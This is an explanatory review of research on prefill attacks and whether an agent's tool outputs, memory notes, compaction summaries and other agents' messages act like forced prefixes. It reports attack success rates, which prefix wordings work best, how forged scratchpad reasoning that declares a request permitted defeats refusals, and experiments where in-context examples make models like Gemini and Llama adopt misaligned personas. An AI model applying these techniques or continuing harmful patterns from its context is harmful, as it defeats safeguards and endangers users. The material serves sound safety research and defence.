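# When an AI agent's own context acts as a forced prefix: tool outputs, memory and messages from other agents

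## Forced prefixes and what fills an agent's context

A forced prefix, or prefill, is text that someone other than the language model sets as the opening of the model's reply. The model then continues from there. Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as making an answer start with the bracket that a data format requires. It is also one of the simplest ways to get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse them.

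An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a file system. As it works, it reads web pages, tool results, its own notes, stored memories and messages from other models. Very little of this text comes from its user, and some of it looks like the start of a behavior that the agent could continue. Whether such text can bring out suppressed behavior, as a forced prefix does, depends on how models generate text and how software labels what they read.

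### Tokens, roles and templates

A large language model produces text in small units, tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token from its context, which means all the text that stands before that token. The software draws one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If $x$ is the request and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens of the reply so far, the draw at step $t$ follows

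$$P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so a token the model just sampled and the same token inserted by someone else enter the calculation identically. A model can treat the two differently only if something in the surrounding text shows that someone else wrote the token.

Chat products add structure on top of this. A developer sends a list of messages, each with a role label that identifies who the text comes from. The documentation of Mistral, a French AI developer, lists four roles: a system message sets the assistant's behavior and background, a user message carries the person's request, an assistant message holds the model's reply, and a tool message returns the output of a function the model called. Reasoning models also work in a scratchpad, or chain of thought, before answering, and special markers show where it starts and ends. A chat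 template then turns the list into one string, with markers around each message, and the model reads only that string. The role labels are tokens in the string, and any influence they have comes from training.

Developers train models to give the labels different authority. Under the usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, the system message outranks the user, the user outranks tool results, and the model should treat a command inside a web page as information about the page. The ranking depends on labels matching where the text came from, but they don't always match, because developers sometimes put text from different sources under one label. Google, for example, advises developers who need to send platform instructions to a Gemini model along with a tool result to append them to the end of the result's text, after two line breaks. The model then has to obey some of the text labeled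 as a tool result and treat the rest only as information. Models also sometimes go by the style of a passage instead of its label.

### The arithmetic of a forced prefix

The programming interface of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a compact definition of prefill: if the last message in a request carries the assistant role, the reply continues immediately from that message's content. (Engineers also use "prefilling" for a caching step that speeds up generation, which is a different thing.) Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put the same idea in symbols. Someone fixes the first $k$ tokens of the reply, written $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$, and the model draws its first token of its own at position $k+1$:

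$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k).$$

A worked example, with invented numbers throughout, shows why this matters. Take a model, A, and a request it ought to refuse. A harmful answer needs an agreeable first token, a second and a third that follow suit, and then a continuation that delivers the content. Suppose the agreeable first token has probability 0.001. Given that token, the next has probability 0.5; given both, the third has 0.8; and given all three, the harmful continuation has 0.9. The chain rule of probability multiplies the factors:

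$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.00036,$$

or about one reply in 2,800. If an outsider fixes the three opening tokens, their factors drop out and 0.9 remains, 2,500 times the original figure. The model's weights are the same as before, and the three tokens taught it nothing about the harmful subject.

A model B with the factors 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.001 usually starts agreeably but almost never goes on to produce the harmful content. The product is again 0.00036, so a tester who counts harmful answers to ordinary requests will rate A and B as equally safe. When the three tokens are forced, A produces the harmful content nine times in ten and B once in a thousand.

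### Shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the safety-trained models of the time resembled model A. They called this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's output distribution mainly over its first few tokens. They compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions. For 330 harmful instructions, they generated harmful answers with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in those answers, they measured the KL divergence between the chat model and its base, which is how much their probability distributions for the next token differ. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as its base model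 did.

A forced prefix can also make a model refuse. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to help, so these few words made the base models look nearly as safe as models with safety training.

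Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training data. In supervised training the model imitates answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts out harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning the model gets its reward on replies that it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for what comes after one. Neither stage gives it practice at recovering. (Supplying that practice is the obvious remedy, and Qi and colleagues tried it with some success.)

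They then forced progressively longer pieces of the harmful answers onto the chat models. The share of harmful completions rose quickly with the number of forced tokens, from near zero to over 50%. An older attack samples many replies at unusual settings, and occasionally one begins with an agreeable word by chance. Qi and colleagues attribute that attack's success to the same weakness. An agent's reply can therefore start badly by accident, without an attacker writing the opening.

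### What newer models do with a prefix

The models in that experiment are now obsolete, but newer models share the weakness. Struppek and colleagues at the safety research organization FAR.AI tested 23 kinds of prefix on 50 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their main test set holds 179 plainly harmful requests, concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each request, they tried five versions of each kind of prefix. They counted that kind as successful on the request if any version drew a reply that two automated judges both rated as strong, usable help.

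Among the large recent models examined most closely, the success rate of the best single strategy ranged from 74% of requests on GLM-4.7 to over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant. Trying all 23 strategies raised the success rate to nearly 100% on almost every model, and to 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The attacker gets five tries with a single strategy and 115 with all 23, which inflates these rates, so they should be compared with the rates for the same number of tries without a prefix. Most of these models refused much more often without a prefix, though DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful reply to 83% of requests. Within a model family, larger models were generally no more resistant.

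The wording of the prefix made a large difference. A generic agreeable opening succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average, and one that named the topic of the request succeeded on 47.1%. Openings that imitated an internal system message or policy reached 73.7%, and those with invented scholarly citations reached 67.5%. An agent's tool results often contain system notices and references too, but this experiment placed them inside the model's own reply.

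When Struppek and colleagues placed the prefix at the start of reasoning models' scratchpads, several models wrote out the harmful content there but refused in the final answer. The researchers count these cases as successful attacks, which is fair when a chat user can read the scratchpad. For an agent, though, the damage depends on the action that follows the reasoning, so the success rate overstates it when a model reasons through something harmful and then declines to act.

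OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B resisted scratchpad prefixes well, with all strategies together succeeding on 25% of requests. In a different setup, where the attacker leaves the scratchpad empty and forces the start of the final answer, a single strategy succeeded on over 90%. GPT-OSS usually begins its reasoning with a short check of whether the request is permitted. When Struppek and colleagues wrote a scratchpad prefix that imitated this check and concluded that the request was fine, success rose to 92.2%. A similar imitation raised the figure for Qwen3-Next Thinking to 54.8%, which is 22.4 percentage points above the best generic strategy, and cutting the reasoning short after the prefix raised it to 83.8%. Checking first protected these models only when they did the check themselves, which matters for agents because their notes and logs are full of records of completed checks.

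### Why the prefix takes hold

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), Kwon, an independent researcher, studied small open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused all of 100 harmful requests, but after a three-word agreeable prefix it refused only 3% of them. Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the request. The probe scored the requests that the model now answered as high for harm as those it had refused. Kwon points out that the architecture prevents the prefix from changing these scores, because the model processes the request before it reaches the prefix. The result still rules out the explanation that the model complied because it had failed to detect the harm.

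Kwon then traced the failure to the early part of the reply. Adding the internal signal for harm back during the first half of the reply restored refusal to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout, while adding it during the second half restored refusal to only 6%. Another intervention blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefix (attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens). This raised refusal from 3% to 24%. When an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was removed instead, refusal was 1%.

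The most informative comparison uses a base model with no safety training, and so no refusal for a prefix to defeat. The same block cut the share of its replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the share stayed at 64% under the matched control. So the base model was also following the prefix. Kwon concludes that the prefix works through ordinary continuation, the tendency of any language model to go on with the text before it, and that safety training adds only a small pull toward refusal. The content of the prefix mattered more than its agreeable tone, since an equally agreeable prefix that pointed toward a poem produced no harmful instructions.

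This finding matters for agents because ordinary continuation operates on the whole context, so other text, such as a web page, might have some of the same effect as a forced prefix. There would be little reason to expect this if a prefix worked by disabling a safety mechanism tied to the reply slot. The evidence is thin, though. The core models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two of them. Some checks used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The attack was weaker on the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which still refused 24% of requests, and the restoration of refusal did not clearly replicate there. Models of the size that companies deploy as agents remain untested.

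### Which closed models still accept a prefix

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can force the opening words of its replies. Customers reach a closed model only through its provider's interface, so the provider decides whether to allow this, and the large providers have mostly stopped doing so. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* still recommended prefilling in October 2025 for fixing formats and keeping a character consistent. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, requests that prefill the last assistant turn return an error on Claude Mythos Preview and on every model from the Claude 4.6 generation onward. Earlier models still accept them, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only one of these that the guide lists as current. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that those two models also reject requests that force a particular tool call, which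 is another way to dictate how a reply begins.

Google made a similar change on July 21, 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). A request now returns an error if its last turn has the model's role (Google, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*). Google's checklists for moving to Gemini 4 include removing prefilled model turns. OpenAI dropped prefilling earlier, and *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its models after GPT-3.5 Turbo did not support it. Mistral still documents a "prefix" flag for prefilling, and its example uses the hosted model mistral-medium-latest.

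These restrictions apply only to the end of the context. Anthropic notes that they don't affect assistant messages elsewhere in a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now also checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this check applies to every account. It is meant to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, but it also prevents developers from rewriting the history before a reasoning block while keeping the block. Neither the restrictions nor the check limits what a web page or file may contain when an agent first opens it.

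### One agent loop, written out

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder of photographs. After two steps, the context might run as follows:

> system prompt → list of tools → memory note → user's task → reasoning 1 → call: list the folder → result: file names → reasoning 2 → call: open the readme file → result: text of the readme → *next token*

In general, if $C_{t-1}$ is the context before step $t$, the model draws some reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$ from its distribution given $C_{t-1}$. The outside world returns an observation $o_t$, and the software appends all three:

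$$C_t = (C_{t-1},\ r_t,\ a_t,\ o_t).$$

This record is the model's only memory of the task, and the software sends it back at each step. On the Claude interface, this includes the system prompt, the tool definitions, the earlier messages and the model's encrypted reasoning. Other people wrote much of what the model conditions on, and in a long task the $o_t$ terms can make up most of the total. The model's own past steps are also fixed by the time it reads them again, so in that sense an agent sets part of its own prefix at every step, even without an attacker.

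The harmless sentence "I have confirmed this is allowed, so next I will rename the files" could appear in any of five places in this context.

| Position | What comes after it | Role label | Apparent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reply | The next token, with nothing in between | Assistant | The model, in the middle of its turn |
| Earlier reply | An end marker and all later messages | Assistant | The model, some steps ago |
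| Tool output | An end marker, then a new reply | Tool | Whoever wrote the page or file |
| Memory note | Often the entire task | System, user or tool, depending on the software | The agent, during a past task |
| Another agent's message | An end marker, then a new reply | Usually user or tool | A second model, perhaps a supervisor |

Only the open reply is a forced prefix. Its sentence has committed the model to renaming, and the most natural next token begins to carry that out. In the other four positions, a marker has closed the message, and the model starts a new reply. In the worked example, a forced prefix removes the early factors from the product, whereas a sentence in a tool output can only change the sizes of the factors, because the model still computes each one with that sentence in its context. The new reply also begins where Qi and colleagues found safety training to be strongest,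 which is a reason to expect a weaker effect from the other channels.

The remaining differences from a forced prefix depend on the source of the text. An earlier reply has the same label and apparent author as a prefix and differs only in position. A tool output has the right position, directly before the new reply, but it has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, and any "I" in it should refer to someone other than the agent. In a memory note, "I" is the agent itself, which may make the note more credible, though it is usually far from the next token. A message from another agent may come from a model with authority over this one or from one doing the same job. Any of these can also act as a continuation cue, presenting earlier text as behavior to carry on rather than information to consult. For example, a log of eleven renamed files followed by a blank twelfth line is a continuation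 cue regardless of its label.

### Three outcomes and two claims

Suppressed behavior is behavior that a model can still produce but that training has made rare under normal prompts. An experiment has to establish both parts of this definition. Struppek and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the first part, that the model can still produce the behavior. They compared their prefixes with "abliterated" copies of three models, made by editing the weights to remove refusal. The edited copies gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests, roughly the same as the original models when an attacker could use every prefix. Two quite different methods produced about the same amount of harmful behavior, which suggests that the original models were already capable of it.

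When an agent does something wrong after reading inserted text, the reason may be one of three, and the photograph folder can illustrate each. Suppose training has taught the agent to ask for an owner's approval before changing shared files.

- A suppressed behavior returns. The agent reads a log in which an earlier worker renamed files without asking, and it goes ahead without asking too. Nothing in the log told it to.
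- The agent obeys a planted order. The readme contains a line telling any AI that opens it to rename the files to a certain pattern, and the agent complies. This is prompt injection, and it has a recognizable signature: if the attacker changes the pattern, the agent's action changes to match.
- The agent simply errs. It misreads a date and renames the wrong files, or it relies on a false note that the owner has agreed.

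The last case is hard to distinguish from the first because a sentence like "I have confirmed this is allowed" both invites continuation and states a fact. An agent that proceeds because it believes the statement has been misinformed, but it may be as disposed to ask for approval as before. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can give another copy of the agent the same information in a form that doesn't invite continuation, such as a line reporting that the owner approved the renaming. If both versions change the agent's conduct equally, the information explains the change. If the first-person version changes it more, continuation probably accounts for the difference. The experiment also needs a neutral passage of similar length in the same position, since long contexts can degrade an agent's performance whatever they contain.

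The idea that an agent's context acts as a forced prefix has a strong and a weak form. Here $B$ is the suppressed behavior and $z$ is a piece of text. The strong form holds that $B$ is about as likely when $z$ arrives as a tool output, a memory or a message as when $z$ begins the reply, and for the same reason. The weak form holds only that $B$ is more likely after $z$ than after a neutral text in the same place, and that the increase isn't explained by $z$ giving an instruction or stating a false fact.

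A controlled experiment can refute the strong form for a given model by moving a text from the reply into a tool result and showing that the effect disappears. That result would not refute the weak form, which is easy to confirm by mistake because prompt injection and misinformation also raise the probability of $B$. Which form is right matters for practical security. If the channels are equivalent, then by closing the last turn, Anthropic and Google have blocked only one of several equally effective routes for an attacker. If the effect is real but weaker in other channels, they have removed an attacker's best tool, and the remaining risk depends on how much of other people's text an agent reads before it acts.

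## The same harmful text as document, tool output or past reply

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the channel matters by showing models the same short pieces of reckless advice as worked examples, reference documents, the models' own past replies and tool outputs. None of their conditions fixes the opening words of the reply, so the study can't compare any channel directly with a forced prefix. It does show how much the other channels differ from one another, and what leads a model to continue the text instead of treating it as something to read.

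### Emergent misalignment, with and without training

The behavior they measured is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they further trained (fine-tuned) language models to write insecure code, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code.

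The format of the training text affects the rate of misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues saw higher rates when the test question was formatted like the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training sets but kept their content, for example by turning medical advice into code. The effect shrank by 52.5% on average.

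*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2026) showed that the effect doesn't require training. A few bad examples in the context can change a model's answers to unrelated questions without changing its weights. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin's group attributes this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger. But the earlier prompts consisted of repeated pairs of prompts and harmful responses, followed by an empty response for the model to fill in. This format both exposes the model to harmful text and invites it to produce more, so the result can't show which one causes the effect.

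### Eight harmful answers in two formats

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues put eight harmful answers from the finance and sports training sets into each prompt. In the demonstration format, each answer followed its original question, under "Prompt" and "Response" headings. In the document format, the same eight answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. A test question followed in both formats. The main model was a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

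The test questions came from an established set of 64, many of them open-ended questions about the model's values and character. For each subject, the researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers and collected one reply per question in each format, which makes 640 replies per format. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each reply $y$, giving it an alignment score $a(y)$ and a coherence score $h(y)$, both from 0 to 100. A reply counts as misaligned when

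$$h(y) \ge 50 \quad \text{and} \quad a(y) < 30.$$

Incoherent replies stay in the total and count as not misaligned.

With financial advice in the context, 30.6% of replies were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%, a gap of 31.6 points. The 95% confidence intervals for the gaps are wide, roughly 20 to 41 points and 22 to 42 points, but the gap was positive in all ten draws for both subjects. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or the law. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home after the demonstrations, but suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people after the documents.

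Two human raters checked 320 of the replies without knowing which format had produced them. The rates based on their agreed labels were 31.3% and 0% for finance and 26.3% and 1.3% for sports, close to the automated judge's figures.

The document format also helps to rule out misinformation as the cause. It contains the same false advice, so a model that went wrong by treating the advice as true should have gone wrong in both formats.

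### What made Gemini continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 replies to each version.

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a header | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as bad examples | 0% |
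| Questions and answers labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue the pattern | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once a label gave the text another purpose, and a log of an assistant's bad answers had little effect either. The request caused the large increases, and its effect was just as strong with documents as with the log, so the text didn't have to look like an assistant's work for Gemini to imitate it. The exception was the demonstrations, which reached 37.5% without a request.

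A second experiment tested whether the request alone could be the cause. The researchers wrote safe advice on the same subjects, matching the harmful advice in length to within two words, and tested both kinds with and without the request on the 35 unrelated questions. With the request, harmful documents produced misaligned replies 54.3% of the time in both finance and sports. Without it, the rates were 0% and 1.4% respectively. Safe documents produced no misaligned replies in either condition. On Gemini, documents rarely caused misaligned replies unless they contained harmful advice and came with a request to continue it.

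Another comparison makes this look less like contagion. Liu and colleagues tried prompts that described a misaligned persona and gave no examples. These produced misaligned replies 68.8% of the time for finance and 42.2% for sports, compared with 66.4% and 53.9% for harmful documents with the request in the same experiment. Since a description worked about as well as eight examples, the examples may do little more than indicate which persona the model should adopt.

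### Past replies compared with tool outputs

The experiment closest to an agent loop used real multi-turn conversations. In one version, the harmful answers appeared as the model's own earlier replies, with the assistant label. In the other, the model had called a function and the same answers came back as tool results. The final user message either was neutral or asked the model to keep to the preceding pattern, style, attitude and decision rule. Liu and colleagues summarize the comparison in one number:

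$$\Gamma = (E_{\text{past, request}} - E_{\text{past, neutral}}) - (E_{\text{tool, request}} - E_{\text{tool, neutral}}),$$

where each $E$ is a percentage of misaligned replies. The first bracket gives the effect of the request when the harmful text is in past replies, and the second gives its effect when the text is in tool outputs. If the role label makes no difference, $\Gamma$ is near zero. For xAI's Grok 4.1 with financial advice,

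$$\Gamma = (35.2 - 0.0) - (1.0 - 0.0) = 34.2,$$

or 34.3 before rounding. Almost all of the request's effect on Grok disappeared when the text arrived as a tool result.

| Model and subject | Past replies: neutral / request | Tool outputs: neutral / request | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% / 52.4% | 0.0% / 44.8% | 2.9 |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% / 45.7% | 1.0% / 45.7% | 0.0 |
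| Grok, finance | 0.0% / 35.2% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 34.3 |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% / 19.0% | 0.0% / 1.9% | 17.1 |

Gemini followed both kinds of history equally. Grok largely resisted the tool version, and in one reply it wrote that it "must decline to continue this pattern" before giving a reasonable answer about criminal justice. Each figure is based on 105 replies. The Grok difference is large but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

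The role label may also affect Gemini despite its equal rates. A human rater judged eleven Gemini replies given after the request to be misaligned, while the automated judge had flagged only two of them. If Gemini complied nearly every time in both versions, the comparison could not have shown an effect of the label.

The neutral columns, where nobody asked the model to continue, matter more for agents. In those columns, eight harmful replies in the model's own history, under the assistant label, led to misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time, even though this channel is the most like a forced prefix.

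That result is hard to reconcile with the demonstration results. On the same 35 questions, written-out demonstrations in four different layouts produced misaligned replies from Gemini between 53% and 68% of the time. The imitation transcripts worked much better than a real one, possibly because a page of examples with a blank at the end has no evident purpose except to fill the blank in the same way, whereas the user's new question gives a real conversation its own purpose. The study doesn't test this explanation.

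### Models that showed no effect

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies after either demonstrations or documents. Grok showed gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 points for a set of false beliefs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance. Older open-weight models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

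The three clean results come from a small screening test with 32 replies per condition. A model with Kimi's rate of 6.2% would produce no misaligned replies in such a test about one time in eight. The test also used only the plain demonstration and document formats, without a request to continue the pattern, so it doesn't show whether these three models would resist that request, which moved Gemini by around 50 points. The results do suggest that not all capable models respond strongly to bare demonstrations.

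### Retrieved documents and a protective system message

Many agents search a collection of documents and read the results. Liu and colleagues built a collection of half harmful and half safe advice, ran 24 searches per subject and gave Gemini the top eight results. Harmful documents made up 26% of the results for finance and 46% for sports. When the prompt presented the results as evidence, Gemini answered finance questions unsafely 1.0% of the time and sports questions 2.6% of the time. When the prompt presented the same results as behavior to follow, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

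A mixed set of search results had a weaker effect on questions unrelated to its subject. With finance documents, 4.5% of coherent replies across the full set of 64 questions were misaligned when the request was present and none were when it was absent, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction.

Finally, as a defense, the researchers tested a system message that marked the block of harmful text as untrusted evidence. They sent the same user message, containing the block and an attack telling the model to continue it, with and without this system message. Without it, a direct request produced misaligned replies 53.3% of the time for finance and 49.5% for sports. A disguised version, which claimed the authority of a system override, produced them 40.0% and 56.2% of the time. With the system message, each of the four rates fell to zero out of 105 replies. In a separate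 check, Gemini could still use the marked text, extracting a verification code from the block in all 64 attempts under each protective message.

The test favored the defense, though, because Liu and colleagues used fixed attacks and did not let an attacker adapt to the system message. The message also both described where the text came from and gave an order that outranks the user's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the order's rank.

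### Obedience or continuation

In the role experiment, the user asks the model to continue, so a model that complies is following its user's instruction, and the harm comes from the pattern it was told to copy. Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction following predicts their results with the request, since a model told to copy earlier advice will give harmful answers if that advice was harmful and safe ones if it was safe. The results with persona prompts fit this reading, and so do those with the system message, because a model that obeys the highest-ranking instruction would behave this way. The researchers looked for a distinct mechanism in gpt-oss-20B, a small open model. They found an internal signal that accompanied harmful content with a request to continue, but changing it altered behavior no more than changes in random directions did.

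The figures for tool outputs therefore give little support even to the weak form of the forced-prefix idea, which excludes effects due to instructions. Gemini's rate falls from 45% to at most 1% without the request. The gap between demonstrations and documents is better evidence because neither format told the model to imitate anything. Formatting a passage as demonstrations was enough to make Gemini, and to a lesser extent Grok, give answers that almost never appeared when the same text was presented as reference material.

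The closest thing to an independent replication also worked without a request. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the context with harmless questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and daily habits. After about ten facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only to about 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its answers deteriorated less. GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant of the three open models.

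Berczi and colleagues treat the persona as a hypothesis that gains credibility with each fact. In their model, evidence from training and evidence from the context add up on the same scale of log-odds:

$$\log O(\text{persona} \mid \text{data}) = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{training}} + \Delta_{\text{context}}.$$

This would explain why the change is sudden, with half of Llama's answers about its identity matching Hitler after around six facts. It would also explain why lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names changed essentially nothing, since they don't point to any particular character. The result qualifies the claim in the title *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, because the facts here were harmless. But Berczi and colleagues didn't present the same facts as a document, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect depends on the question-and-answer format.

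They conclude that training and context act on the same underlying state. Li, Dai and colleagues have evidence that the two are not equivalent. Their fine-tuned models misbehaved most on questions similar to the training data, but models prompted to adopt an evil persona showed no such pattern. If examples in the context work more like a persona prompt than like fine-tuning, "role-play" may be a better name than "emergent misalignment" for what Gemini did, although an agent with access to files and accounts does the same damage when it acts in character.

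### Continuation cues that nobody asked for

A sensible user wouldn't tell an agent to preserve the attitude and decision rule of a harmful tool result, but an agent's own records can be a milder cue to continue a pattern. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes this problem in Manus, an agent that Ji's team built and whose tasks take about 50 tool calls on average. When the context fills up with similar actions and results, the agent tends to repeat the pattern even after it has stopped being useful. It often did this while reviewing a batch of 20 résumés, for example. Ji's team responded by slightly varying the wording and layout of the records.

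Ji also recommends leaving failed actions in the context, because an agent that sees the error message is less likely to repeat the action. This fits the finding that answers labeled as bad examples had no effect on Gemini. A record of misconduct may discourage repetition if it ends in an error, but a record that ends in apparent success lacks that deterrent. Ji offers no measurements for either observation.

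Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured a pattern that models continue without being asked to. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Then they edited the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned before answering. The experiment concerns ordinary arithmetic mistakes, which training hadn't suppressed. Still, it shows that a model's history alone can prompt it to continue a pattern, and that reasoning may remove the effect. Testing this with misconduct requires a history of bad actions that the model can either continue or report, as in an evaluation in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

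Agent software sometimes writes the cue to continue in plain words. When a conversation grows too long, the software can replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic's sample code in *Session memory compaction* (Shamon, 2026) has Claude summarize its completed and unfinished work, then deletes the earlier messages and puts the summary into a new message that ends "Continue from where we left off." That message is labeled as the user's, although no user wrote it. The summary may include material from tool results, so text from the lowest-ranked source can end up under a higher-ranked label, followed by an instruction to continue. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, also continues from such a summary when someone resumes a session after compaction.

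This cue is much weaker than the one that affected Gemini, because it refers to the work rather than to attitude or style. Liu and colleagues didn't test wording like it. It is also harder to defend against. A system message can instruct an agent to treat a web page only as evidence, but the agent can't treat the summary that way, because the summary is meant to let the agent continue its work.

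## Web pages that imitate the model's own reasoning or a user's turn

An attacker who plants text in a web page can imitate a higher-ranked source. The agent's software labels the page as a tool result whatever it contains, but the model may give the text more authority than that label allows if it resembles the model's scratchpad or opens with a copy of the marker for a user's turn. Compaction differs because it can accidentally give tool text a higher-ranked label.

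### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into material a language model reads, so that the model follows them as though its user or developer had given them. Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote about such attacks on GPT-3 in 2022. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) traces indirect prompt injection, the form that threatens agents, to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In this form, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page or an email instead of giving them to the model directly.

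In the standard case Chang and colleagues describe, a user gives the agent an instruction $I_u$ that requires a tool call, and the tool's response contains another instruction, $I_a$, from the attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out $I_a$, often by calling a second tool. The attacker can't see $I_u$ or the agent's prompts and controls only the tool's response, which is one observation $o_t$ in the agent loop.

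Developers responded by training models on the instruction hierarchy, and scores on injection benchmarks improved greatly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out that a model could score well in two ways. It could recognize that a passage is a tool result and treat any command in it as information, however the attacker words it. Or it could recognize a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, but then new wording may get through. They cite 2025 work in which human testers and adaptive attacks almost always defeated models with near-perfect scores, and conclude that the models of the time mainly recognized familiar attacks.

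### Forged reasoning in chat messages

To test this, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should fail against any model that tracks where text comes from. They add forged reasoning to a harmful request. The forgery imitates the style of the target model's scratchpad and concludes that the request is permitted. They send both in a single user message, and the model then reasons and answers as usual.

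The test set was StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests when they came alone or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, o4-mini and the two GPT-OSS models complied with over 80%, and three versions of GPT-5 complied with between 17% and 52%. The average across the six was about 60%. Three models from other developers, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, complied with between 74% and 92%.

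These are cases of suppressed behavior returning. The models could already produce the answers but almost never did under ordinary conditions. The user made the same request with and without the forgery, so obedience to a new order can't explain the increase. Misinformation could still explain it, because the forged passage also contains the false claim that some policy allows the request.

Two further experiments make misinformation an unlikely explanation. In the first, the forged reasoning gave absurd grounds for complying, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. These passages succeeded 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. If the model had treated the argument as a stranger's claim, the plausible passages should have done better by a wider margin. In the second, another language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument, and the success rate fell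 from 61% to 10%.

The rewriting experiment is close to the control that the photograph-folder example needed. It supports the weak form of the forced-prefix idea, at least for text in a user's message. But the comparison depends on the rewriting model having preserved the argument's force as well as its content.

Ye and colleagues also changed one feature of style at a time in the attacks on gpt-oss-20b. Turning the clipped, fragmentary sentences typical of a scratchpad into normal ones reduced success from 61% to 26%. Replacing the phrase "The user", with which this model often begins its reasoning, reduced it to 42%. Replacing "we" and "us" had little effect. (The starting figure of 61% doesn't match the rate of over 80% for the same model in the main experiment.)

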